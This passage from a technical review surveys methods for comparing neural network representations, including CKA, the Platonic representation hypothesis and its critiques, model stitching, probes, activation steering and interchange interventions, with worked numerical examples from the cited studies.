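CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator of CKA adds up the squared products between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other. We can also interpret CKA by making a table for each layer of how similar its responses to every pair of inputs are, as in representational similarity analysis. CKA measures how well the two tables agree. It ranges from 0 to 1 and requires no fitted weights.

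Rotating a layer's activations, flipping their signs, reordering the units or rescaling all of them equally doesn't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. If one layer holds two independent features with a variance of 1, (x₁, x₂), and another holds (x₁, 10x₂), each layer predicts the other perfectly, but their CKA is only 0.71.

Kornblith and colleagues defend CKA's sensitivity to stretching by pointing to how networks learn. Gradient descent learns directions with large variance first, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar principal components, the directions along which their activations vary most. An index that ignored stretching would miss this similarity. This is a good reason to use CKA to study training, but a weaker reason to use it to compare what layers contribute to the output, because later weights can compensate for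 a stretch.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers have drawn broad conclusions from similarity indices. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives and different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and better networks would recover more of the world behind them.

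Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks were more similar to each other. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many of those images had their own caption among the ten. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models.

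The overlap still reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

Their theoretical argument concerns contrastive learners, which train by distinguishing observations that occur together from random pairs. In an idealized case, the similarity that such a network assigns to two observations a and b approaches

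log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

If forks and plates occur together eight times more often than chance, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.1. If every event in the world had exactly one image and one caption, the images and captions would have the same statistics, so both networks would learn the same similarities. But real captions leave things out, and pictures can't show a belief in free speech, an example Huh and colleagues give. They expect such gaps to limit convergence, but not necessarily by enough to matter in practice.

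In causal terms, the scene is a common cause of both inputs:

vision model's activity ← image ← scene → caption → language model's activity

Agreement between the models is therefore evidence that both carry information about the scene. It does not settle whether they use that information in the same way, but critics have mostly asked whether the similarity is real.

### Chance similarity and coarse neighbours

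*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that width and depth can both raise the similarity scores of larger networks even when their representations are no more alike. If two unrelated layers each spread their variance evenly over 50 directions, their expected CKA on 1,024 inputs is about 0.05, but with wider layers that use 500 directions it is about 0.49. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

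To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images and repeated the whole search for the best layers. They took the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed as the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.17, and any score below the threshold becomes 0. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

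Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a real trend. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that produced the best score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after calibration. They therefore consider convergence on the overall arrangement an open question.

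The neighbour measure can overstate agreement when the set of items is small, as *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes. Among only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be whatever other vehicles are in the set, so two models can agree because there are no closer matches. With millions of items, the nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose for the vision model and captions about the same make for the language model. When the researchers kept the original 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items, the overlap between the vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same test.

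When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. Shi and colleagues argue from this that the collapse is at least partly due to scale, since ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024. This still does not support the broad claim, because identical representations would agree at every scale. Models of the same kind come much closer to doing so than vision and language models do.

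Koepke and colleagues also compared models on pictures with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between different vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by representational similarity analysis. Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, so a high score may mean the models agree about a few broad categories. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words.

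Describing the structure differently does not avoid the problem of scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates which items are related from how far apart they are. Shi and colleagues report that it finds convergence in minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. Although each tree covers the whole collection, agreement between two trees can be mostly local, because every such tree must link each item to its nearest neighbour. In the comparisons of vision and language that Shi and colleagues studied, these links made up about 88% of those that the two trees shared.

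Researchers also disagree about whether better language models still become more similar to vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the original trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between neighbour overlap and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the correlation seems to depend on how informative a caption is rather than how long it is. Scores on a mathematics test showed no significant correlation.

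With good captions, the overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. It was even higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained to match each other. These results are much stronger than the original 0.16, but they do not resolve the objection about fine detail, because Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

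Shuffling the inputs is also a weak baseline. It shows what two networks would score if their activity were unrelated, but even untrained networks that receive the same text have related activity, because similar sentences produce similar activations in both. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made them less alike. This comparison doesn't explain agreement between vision and language, because it involves only language models, but it shows that a high CKA can arise without training.

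*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what they converge to. The evidence is good for broad categories but poor for fine distinctions, and how it changes as models improve depends on the index, the captions and the benchmark. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that similarity cannot establish what a representation stands for, so researchers also need to examine how the representation works within the system.

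### Identical layers with different roles

Two networks could reach a perfect score on every index and still use their layers differently. For example, suppose networks A and B each receive two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, and copy both into a hidden layer. Network A then outputs x₁, and network B outputs x₂.

The hidden layers are identical, so linear prediction, CKA and the overlap of neighbours all equal 1, and calibration changes nothing. Zone generalization is also 1 for each matching pair of units, and there are no leftovers. All of these measures correctly show that the layers respond to the input in the same way.

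If we now add 1 to the second hidden unit, h₂, and change nothing else, network A's output stays the same, while network B's rises by 1. In do-notation, P(output | do(h₂)) depends on h₂ in B but not in A. So the layers have different roles, even though they carry the same information and have the same response.

Here comparing the outputs would also reveal the difference, but only if x₁ and x₂ differ in at least one test input. If they are always equal, the outputs match too, and the networks look the same from input to output. To tell them apart, the researcher must either find an input in which the two numbers differ or intervene on a hidden unit. With natural pictures and stories, networks could easily agree on a large test set while relying on different properties that occur together.

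### The same function from different layers

Networks can also compute the same function with hidden layers that look unrelated. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for linear networks with one hidden layer:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

W₁ turns the input x into the hidden activations, and W₂ turns those into the output ŷ. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden activations change but the output does not. The hidden activations can vary even more when some input features are irrelevant to the task, because the hidden layer can carry those features as long as W₂ cancels them out. Braun and colleagues took a network that assigns items to places in a hierarchy and chose weights that still solved the task perfectly but made the hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

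They divide the solutions into two kinds. In task-specific solutions, the training data fully determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer, so the hidden representations can differ only by rotations and reflections. This happens, for instance, when the weights are as small as the task allows. In task-agnostic solutions, such as the elephant, the similarities depend on the particular weights.

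The researchers then varied the weights at random, while keeping each network's solution perfect, and compared the hidden layers. On average, linear prediction was slightly better between networks that computed the same function than between networks that computed different ones, but the kind of solution mattered more. Task-agnostic layers predicted others well because they also carried irrelevant features of the input. Task-specific layers predicted task-agnostic ones badly, even when both networks computed the same function. The results of representational similarity analysis varied unpredictably whenever the comparison included a task-agnostic network.

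This is a problem for brain scores, which also use linear prediction. A layer that retains a lot of information about the stimulus has an advantage over one that retains only what its task requires, even if only the second computes what the brain region does.

Why, then, do trained networks often resemble each other? Braun and colleagues looked for pressures that would rule out task-agnostic solutions. Good performance on new data does not rule them out, and neither does robustness to noise in the input. Robustness to noise in the weights does. Take a network with a single hidden unit that should reproduce its input, so that w₂w₁ = 1, and let the input have a variance of 1. If each weight receives independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared error is

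σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴

With noise of σ = 0.1, the error is about 0.02 when both weights are 1, but about 1 when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The two networks compute the same function without noise, but only the balanced one stays accurate when noise is added. In larger networks, the need to tolerate noise leaves only task-specific solutions. If brains and artificial networks both have to tolerate unreliable connections, this might lead them to develop similar representations.

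The proofs cover only linear networks with one hidden layer, but Braun and colleagues also tested a ReLU network trained to recognize handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its answers on the training images. They also made changes that preserve the network's function exactly, such as adding hidden units whose outputs the network never uses. These units still change how similar the hidden layer's responses to different inputs are.

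Braun and colleagues constructed these solutions deliberately, so their results do not show how often ordinary training produces them. Their digit network, trained from small initial weights, began with a task-specific representation. In practice, networks that compute similar functions may therefore often have similar layers, but a researcher who relies on this is assuming something about how the networks learned.

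### Features that dominate a layer

After ordinary training, how strongly a layer represents a feature can also differ from how much the feature matters to the output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. Each feature had its own output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new data.

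In the last layer before the output, the easy feature nevertheless accounted for far more of the variance. When the researchers kept only the two largest principal components of one network's activations, its output remained perfectly accurate for the easy feature but fell to chance for the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature recovered only when they kept at least four components. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance without closing it. Features that were common in the training data also accounted for more variance than equally difficult rare ones.

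To check that the network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues calculated, for each feature, the difference between the network's activations when the feature was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. They could reverse every answer about one feature without changing any answer about the other, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature, which had less variance, took a smaller change than reversing those about the easy one.

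Indices that weight features by their variance can therefore miss features that the output depends on. Suppose one layer holds (10a, b) and another holds (10a, c), where a, b and c are independent and each have variance 1. The CKA between the layers is 0.9999, and each layer predicts 99% of the other's variance. If one network outputs a and b, and the other outputs a and c, then half of each network's output is unrelated to the other's, but this barely lowers either index.

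Lampinen and colleagues found a similar error with representational similarity analysis. They compared networks that each computed two features of varying difficulty. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. They speculate that if easy features also dominate brain activity, a model could explain most of the variance in a region and still miss the region's most complex computations.

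The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and one popular optimizer represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias with a fixed rule.

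### Comparing what activations do

One response is to compare layers by their effect on the output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word a vector, the change in a hidden layer's activation that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. For an image classifier, the vectors stand for classes instead of words. In vision and language models, these sets of vectors approximately matched after a single rotation fitted on only some of the words.

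They also tested the match by intervening on a vision–language model, a network that answers questions about pictures. They took a word's vector from a model trained only on text, rotated it and added it to the vision–language model's activations for one part of an image. The vision–language model then named a different object in that part of the image, but not elsewhere.

This experiment provides evidence about roles, which CKA and neighbour overlap cannot. But the network that received the vector had learned to describe pictures in words, so a network trained only on pictures might respond differently. A vector that can change an answer when a researcher adds it may also differ from the activity that produces the answer to an ordinary picture.

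## Model stitching: running one network on another's activations

In model stitching, a researcher runs the late layers of one network on the output of another network's early layers and checks whether the combination still works. This is an intervention because it replaces the activations that the late layers would normally receive. It can therefore reveal differences that a similarity index misses, since an index only compares activations that the two networks produced separately.

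### Joining two networks

The network that supplies the early layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the late layers is the receiver. The researcher freezes both and inserts a small trainable map between them. The map is usually affine, which means that each of its outputs is a weighted sum of the sender's activations plus a constant. Even networks of the same size need it because training gives each network's activations their own coordinate system, as *NinaXander* (2026) describes for language models. The researcher trains only the map, usually to reduce errors on a task, and then measures on new data

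stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the intact receiver

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* and called the stitched networks "Franken-CNNs". Their receiver was AlexNet, which misclassified 43% of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without a trained map between the two networks, the error of a stitched network was over 99%. With one, replacing AlexNet's first convolutional layer with that of a network trained to recognize places left the error at 43%. Replacing all five convolutional layers with that network's raised the error to 65%, compared with 50% when the layers came from another ImageNet network. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers describe images generally, while later layers are more specific to the task.

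Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to test whether all successful networks learn roughly the same representations (the "Anna Karenina" scenario) or each learns different ones (the "snowflakes" scenario). Replacing one network's early layers with those of a network that had started from different random weights lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. The drop was at most 5 points when one network had learned from labelled pictures and the other almost entirely without labels. Early layers trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000. A similarity index could show that these two networks differed, but not which was better.

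### What the intervention tests

If h_A is the sender's activation, h_B the receiver's and s the map, the researcher observes

P(receiver's output | do(h_B = s(h_A)))

Stitching measures what matters to the receiver. For example, adding 1,000 random units to a layer lowers its CKA with other layers, but Bansal and colleagues point out that a map can give them zero weight. Stitching can also catch differences that barely affect CKA, such as the one between the layers (10a, b) and (10a, c). No map can recover b from a and c, so the stitched network will fail if the receiver has to output a and b.

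However, the researcher intervenes only on the receiver. The stitched network leaves out the sender's late layers, so the result can't depend on what they do. For example, the two networks with identical hidden layers, one of which outputs x₁ and the other x₂, can be stitched in both directions with no penalty, although neither uses the number that the other outputs. A successful stitch therefore shows that the receiver can use information in the sender's activations, once a trained map has transformed them, but not that the sender uses that information itself.

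A successful stitch does not always show that the sender supplies the information the receiver normally uses, because the map between them can learn to substitute something else.

### Colours, birdsong and random noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that they had trained to rely on different information. One network learned to recognize handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another learned to name the colour of plain patches with no digits. The researchers then trained a map from the colour network to the digit network, using pictures in which each digit always had the same background colour. The digit network alone classified 97.8% of these pictures correctly. It reached 99.9% when the colour network's first layers replaced its own.

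There are two possible explanations. The colour network's early layers may have passed on the shapes of the digits, although its task never required them. Or the map may have learned to turn each colour into activations that make the receiver output the matching digit. To rule out the first explanation, Smith and colleagues used a receiver trained on grey digits, and trained and tested the map on plain colour patches, which contain no digits. The stitched network still labelled 100% of the patches correctly, wherever the researchers joined the two networks.

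They also tried larger networks and less closely related tasks:

| Sender | Receiver | Accuracy when joined at the earliest point | Accuracy when joined before the last layer | Accuracy to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | Grey digits | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet, ten categories | Birdsong, ten species | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Random clusters | ImageNet | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |
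| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

In each case, the stitched network had to classify the sender's kind of input. The baseline is usually the receiver's accuracy on its own task. Stylized ImageNet consists of photographs repainted so that their textures no longer reveal the category, so a network has to rely on shapes. For the network trained on Stylized ImageNet, the researchers instead used its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, which was higher than its accuracy on the stylized images. To make the random clusters, the researchers picked a random point for each category and scattered artificial activations around it.

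Smith and colleagues think that stitching worked largely because the sender's activations formed separate clusters, whatever information had produced them. Geometry supports this explanation. An affine map can send any three points that are not on one line to any three targets, and it can likewise send ten cluster centres to any ten targets if the centres span nine dimensions. It can therefore send each cluster to an activation that the receiver already assigns to the desired label. The maps in these experiments had less freedom because they applied the same weights at every position in the image, and the random clusters failed at the two earliest stitching points.

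Results from stitching just before the last layer are the least informative about the receiver. Only its linear classifier remains after that point, and a trained affine map followed by a fixed linear classifier can generally do whatever a newly trained linear classifier could. The 88.4% accuracy therefore shows that the ImageNet network separates ten kinds of picture, but it is almost no evidence about the birdsong network. Stitching one block earlier gave an accuracy of 75.6%, just below the accuracy to beat.

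In another experiment, the researchers stitched a digit-recognition network to itself but trained the map with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The training succeeded when they stitched at the later layers. The network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart, yet the map could make the representation of a 7 serve as that of an 8.

Most of these experiments trained the map on a task the receiver had never learned, unlike the main experiments by Bansal and colleagues. They therefore show only that the networks in the 2021 study could have relied on different features despite a low penalty, not that the networks did.

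### How much of the work does the map do?

The more freedom the map has, the less we can learn about the two networks from a successful stitch. In an extreme case, Bansal and colleagues retrained all the late layers instead of a small map, and the result could no longer distinguish a trained sender from one with random weights. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity relative to the maps allowed. Two layers are similar for a task if neither provides information about the task that those maps can extract beyond what the other provides. Whether two layers count as similar can therefore change with the set of maps.

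Limiting the map further does not necessarily help. Smith and colleagues penalized large weights in the map between a colour network and a digit network. With a weak penalty, accuracy was still at least 99.9%. With a penalty ten times as strong, accuracy fell to 66% at one stitching point. But stitching the colour network to itself at that point gave only 23%, so the stronger penalty had ruled out a perfect match as well as the false one.

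A sender with random weights is a more useful control. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests it as a way to measure unwanted learning in the map. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the penalty for such a sender was high in late layers but low in early ones, so a successful stitch in an early layer is weak evidence of what training has produced. The control would also have shown that the result with colour patches was misleading, because an untrained sender reached 100% there too. However, it is not completely reliable, since in a test with a smaller network, some untrained senders failed where a trained colour network succeeded.

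Stitching in both directions can show that one network supplies something the other lacks, but the colour and digit networks also passed this test. With the digit network as sender, the colour network's accuracy on the coloured digits rose from 68.6% to 98.5%. If higher accuracy meant a better representation, as Bansal and colleagues had proposed, each network's representation would be better than the other's. The digit network also improved when stitched to itself, from 97.8% to 99.5%, and this gain must come from the map and its training.

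This self-stitch is a control because it shows how much the same map improves a single network. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this control with two large vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*. The two networks stitched together did better than either stitched to itself, so the map's capacity alone could not explain the gain.

### Training the map differently

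Mai and colleagues also found that a stitch can fail because of how researchers train the map. They joined the two networks after the second of 24 layers and tested them on satellite images. Accuracy was 25.1% when they trained the map only on the task, and 51.7% when they first trained it to reproduce the receiver's final activations and then trained it on the task. The networks and the type of map were the same in both cases, so the lower accuracy did not mean that the sender lacked the information.

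Training the stitching map on the task can also make layers look more similar than they are. *Model Stitching* (2023) reported unexpectedly high accuracy in small image networks, even between layers at very different depths. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, checked whether layers scored as most similar to themselves under stitching. Only 64% of layers did in one type of image network, and 24% in another. The trained maps often produced activations unlike any the receiving network normally has, yet these activations still led to the right answers.

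Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which trains the map to reproduce the receiver's own activations for the same picture. Direct matching always rated a layer as most similar to itself, which is an easy test because leaving the activations unchanged gives a perfect match. A harder test is to find the corresponding layer in a separately trained copy of the network. In the first type of network, CKA found it in 96% of cases, direct matching in 66%, and training the map on the task in 35%.

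Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, change the training inputs instead. For each training picture x, they adjust random noise until it produces almost the same activations in the sender as x does. They then train the map so that the stitched network responds to the resulting input, x′, as the intact receiver does. Because the sender's activations for x and x′ are almost the same, the stitched network's responses to them are nearly the same too. Its response to x can therefore match the receiver's only if the receiver also responds similarly to x and x′.

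Suppose the sender encodes only colour and x is a 7 on a red background. The generated x′ will be red but need not contain a 7. The digit network will not detect a 7 in it, so the map cannot learn that red stands for 7.

The researchers tested this with a sender that had learned to classify pictures by an added pixel whose colour indicated the category, and a receiver that had learned from ordinary pictures. Their deep layers appeared highly similar under standard stitching, even with direct matching. With the new training inputs, similarity fell to chance. It fell much less for two networks that had learned from the same ordinary pictures.

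Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of the true similarity to check such results against. The receiver may also respond to the generated images in ways it never responds to photographs. The method compares what the two networks' early layers ignore, and doesn't test what the sender's late layers use. The networks that output x₁ and x₂ would still pass, because their hidden layers are identical.

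### Moving features between language models

Stitching also works between some language models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained affine maps in both directions between smaller and larger models of the same family. They trained the maps only to reproduce activations, so the maps could not learn next-token prediction directly. When the early layers of GPT-2 small fed the late layers of the larger GPT-2 medium, the average loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The stitched model therefore gave the correct next token about 27% less probability, on average, than GPT-2 medium did. When the early layers of GPT-2 medium fed the late layers of GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.35, worse than either model alone.

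*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found that affine maps between independently trained language models preserved performance only in the last one or two layers. It interprets this as compatibility between the models' outputs, not as evidence of shared reasoning. This interpretation is sensible because the receiving model has little computation left to do at that point.

Chen and colleagues also used their maps to transfer individual features between models, including steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction in a layer's activations that researchers can adjust to change a model's behaviour. Vectors transferred between two Gemma 2 models could make the receiving model answer in another language without being asked to, although this worked well for some languages and poorly for others. The successful transfers show that the receiving model can respond to a transferred direction much as it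 does to one found in its own activations.

They came closer to comparing roles in an experiment on a feature in GPT-2 small that makes part of the network attend to a marker at the start of the text. Removing the feature's contribution reduced this attention. After transferring the feature to GPT-2 medium, they found a part of that model where removing it had the same effect. Unlike an ordinary stitch, this experiment intervened on the feature in both networks. But it involved only one feature, and the researchers found the matching effect by searching the second model, where they also found the feature having the opposite effect.

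## Probes and swapped activations: testing whether networks use a representation alike

Stitching replaces activations only in the receiving network, so it can't show how the sending network uses them. To test whether two networks use a representation alike, researchers have to change it in both and compare the effects. The same applies to one network that handles two kinds of input. Researchers usually begin by locating the representation with a probe.

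### What a probe can show

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. An encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting activity from properties of the input. If a probe works on new inputs, the activations carry the information, but later layers may not use it. The earlier example had two networks with identical hidden layers, one of which outputs x₁ and the other x₂. A probe can read both numbers from either network, although each network uses only one of them.

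In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied language models that reason in "latent thoughts", vectors that the network feeds back into itself instead of writing out its steps in words. In one task, the model must follow links between concepts to reach a target. Earlier researchers had stopped one such model, Coconut, after each latent thought and measured the probability it gave to each possible next concept. The probability was spread over several candidates at first and then concentrated on those that led to the target. This looked like breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a graph one step at a time.

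Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern, but removing every latent thought only reduced Coconut's accuracy from 98.0% to 97.8%. The pattern also appeared in a control model with fixed, learned tokens in place of the thoughts. But on arithmetic problems, removing the thoughts cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

The network might have used the thoughts when they were present and compensated when they were missing, as the monkeys' brains did when researchers silenced a parietal area. So Aswal and colleagues also tested the thoughts without removing them. They ran the model on a prompt with a different answer and replaced its activations, one position at a time, with those from the original prompt. In the graph task, replacing activations at the prompt's words largely recovered the original output, but replacing those at the thoughts did not recover it at all.

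### One board, several games

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, compared probes with edits in networks that play variants of the board game Othello. In Othello, players trap rows of each other's pieces on an 8 × 8 board and flip them. Researchers had already shown that a transformer trained only on lists of moves develops a representation of the board, which linear probes can read. Chawla and colleagues added three variants to the classic game:

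- NoMidFlip has the same rules for legal moves, but only the two outermost trapped pieces flip.
- DelFlank has a different starting position and looser rules for legal moves, and trapped pieces disappear from the board.
- Iago is the classic game with the names of the squares scrambled.

Each eight-layer transformer trained on 40 million matches, half from one board game and half from another, so it had to play both. A separate probe for each game then learned to classify every square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Each probe has 192 directions in the network's activations, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares.

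To edit the board, the researchers added one of these directions, w, to the activations h at every layer:

h → h + γw

Here γ sets the strength of the edit. For example, they could change a square from "mine" to "yours" and check whether the network now predicted the moves legal on the altered board. They made these edits both with the probe for the game being played and with the probe for the other game. For Iago, they instead looked for a rotation of the activations that would turn one game into the other.

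| Pair of games | Cosine similarity of the probes | Similarity after the best rotation | Result of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | About 0.95 | Up to about 0.05 higher | The other game's probe worked nearly as well |
| Classic and DelFlank | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers | The other game's probe worked nearly as well |
| Classic and Iago | About 0.03 | 0.98 | A single rotation turned classic games into Iago games |

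The similarities after rotation need a baseline, because even random probes reach 0.68 when rotated to match as well as possible.

Probe similarity was a poor guide to the effect of an edit. The effect changed little when similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.67, and the representations of Iago and the classic game corresponded closely even though their probe similarity was near zero. When Chawla and colleagues fed classic moves to the network and rotated its activations at any layer except the last, it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, it did worse than random guessing.

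Their explanation is that the network keeps one representation of the board for both games. The probes can still differ, because a probe uses any activity that helps classify a square, including activity that later layers don't use. Suppose later layers get a square's state from only the first of three coordinates, and the two probes have the directions (0.82, 0.57, 0) and (0.82, 0, 0.57). Their cosine similarity is 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.67, but edits with either probe have the same effect because both change the first coordinate by 0.82.

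Strong edits could also hide a real difference. Suppose only DelFlank's direction matters, and the predictions change once the activations have moved 2 units along it. With γ = 5 and directions of length 1, DelFlank's probe moves them 5 units along it and the classic probe about 3.4, so both edits succeed. With γ = 2.5, the distances are 2.5 and 1.7, so only the edit with DelFlank's probe succeeds. Chawla and colleagues used γ = 5 at all eight layers and acknowledge that this may be too strong. Repeating the edits at several strengths would help distinguish the two explanations.

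If both games share a board representation, the network still needs a way to select the right rules. Many openings are legal in both the classic game and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The researchers traced this selection to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers, which is active mainly for squares whose state differs between the games. They then steered this circuit during openings legal in both games and measured the probability on moves legal in only one game. The classic game's share of this probability was 0.48 before steering, 0.68 after steering towards the classic game, and 0.01 after steering towards NoMidFlip.

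Removing the circuit hardly affected ordinary play: the total probability of legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A researcher who tested only positions where the games agree would have missed this increase.

Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and used a single architecture. Both games also ran in the same network, so the same later layers processed both boards. Swapping activations between separate networks would require a way to translate between them.

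### Swapping activations between inputs

Adding a probe's direction to a network's activations can put the network in a state that no input would produce. An interchange intervention instead replaces an activation with one the network had on another input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used these swaps alongside probes to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm.

Suppose a network computes (a + b) × c, and we suspect that one of its units holds the sum S = a + b. We choose two inputs:

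- The base input is a = 1, b = 2, c = 4. The sum is 3 and the output is 12.
- The source input is a = 5, b = 3, c = 1. The sum is 8 and the output is 8.

In the algorithm, replacing the base input's sum with the source input's gives 8 × 4 = 32. We then run the network on the base input but overwrite the unit with the value it had on the source input. The swap succeeds if the network outputs 32. If the unit holds only a, the network will output (5 + 2) × 4 = 28, and the swap fails.

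*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm produce the same output. Some swaps are uninformative, because swapping between two inputs with the same sum should not change the output. The accuracy therefore needs to be compared with the proportion of matches when nothing is swapped.

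Networks often spread a variable over many units. Suppose one unit holds S + c and another holds S − c, so their values are 7 and −1 on the base input and 9 and 7 on the source input. Copying only the first unit gives 9 and −1, which later layers will decode as S = 4 and c = 5, so the output is 20. To transfer only the sum S, we have to change half the total of the two units from 3 to 8 and leave half their difference at 4. The units are then 12 and 4, and the output is 32.

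*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such combinations automatically. DAS learns a rotation of the activations that puts the variable in a few coordinates, then swaps only those coordinates. In a test of logical inference, it reached 100% accuracy for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal".

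### Different circuits for common and rare words

Swapping activations can also show whether two parts of a network that look different perform the same function. Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of components and connections that preserves most of the network's performance on a task. Finding different circuits for two kinds of input does not by itself show that the network processes them differently.

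Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this inference in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy from a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should output D. The researchers took the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a mixed control set. They ran an automatic search for circuits three times for each set in each model and found 75 in total.

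The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band also improved performance on the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped activations between inputs from different bands and found that the representations were interchangeable.

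Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits. If two connections can perform the same function, the search may remove one of them, and small differences between the inputs can determine which. The differences between circuits therefore seem to come largely from the search rather than from how the model processes the tokens.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. Removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. The tests detected this difference, both in the circuits and in what the circuits did.

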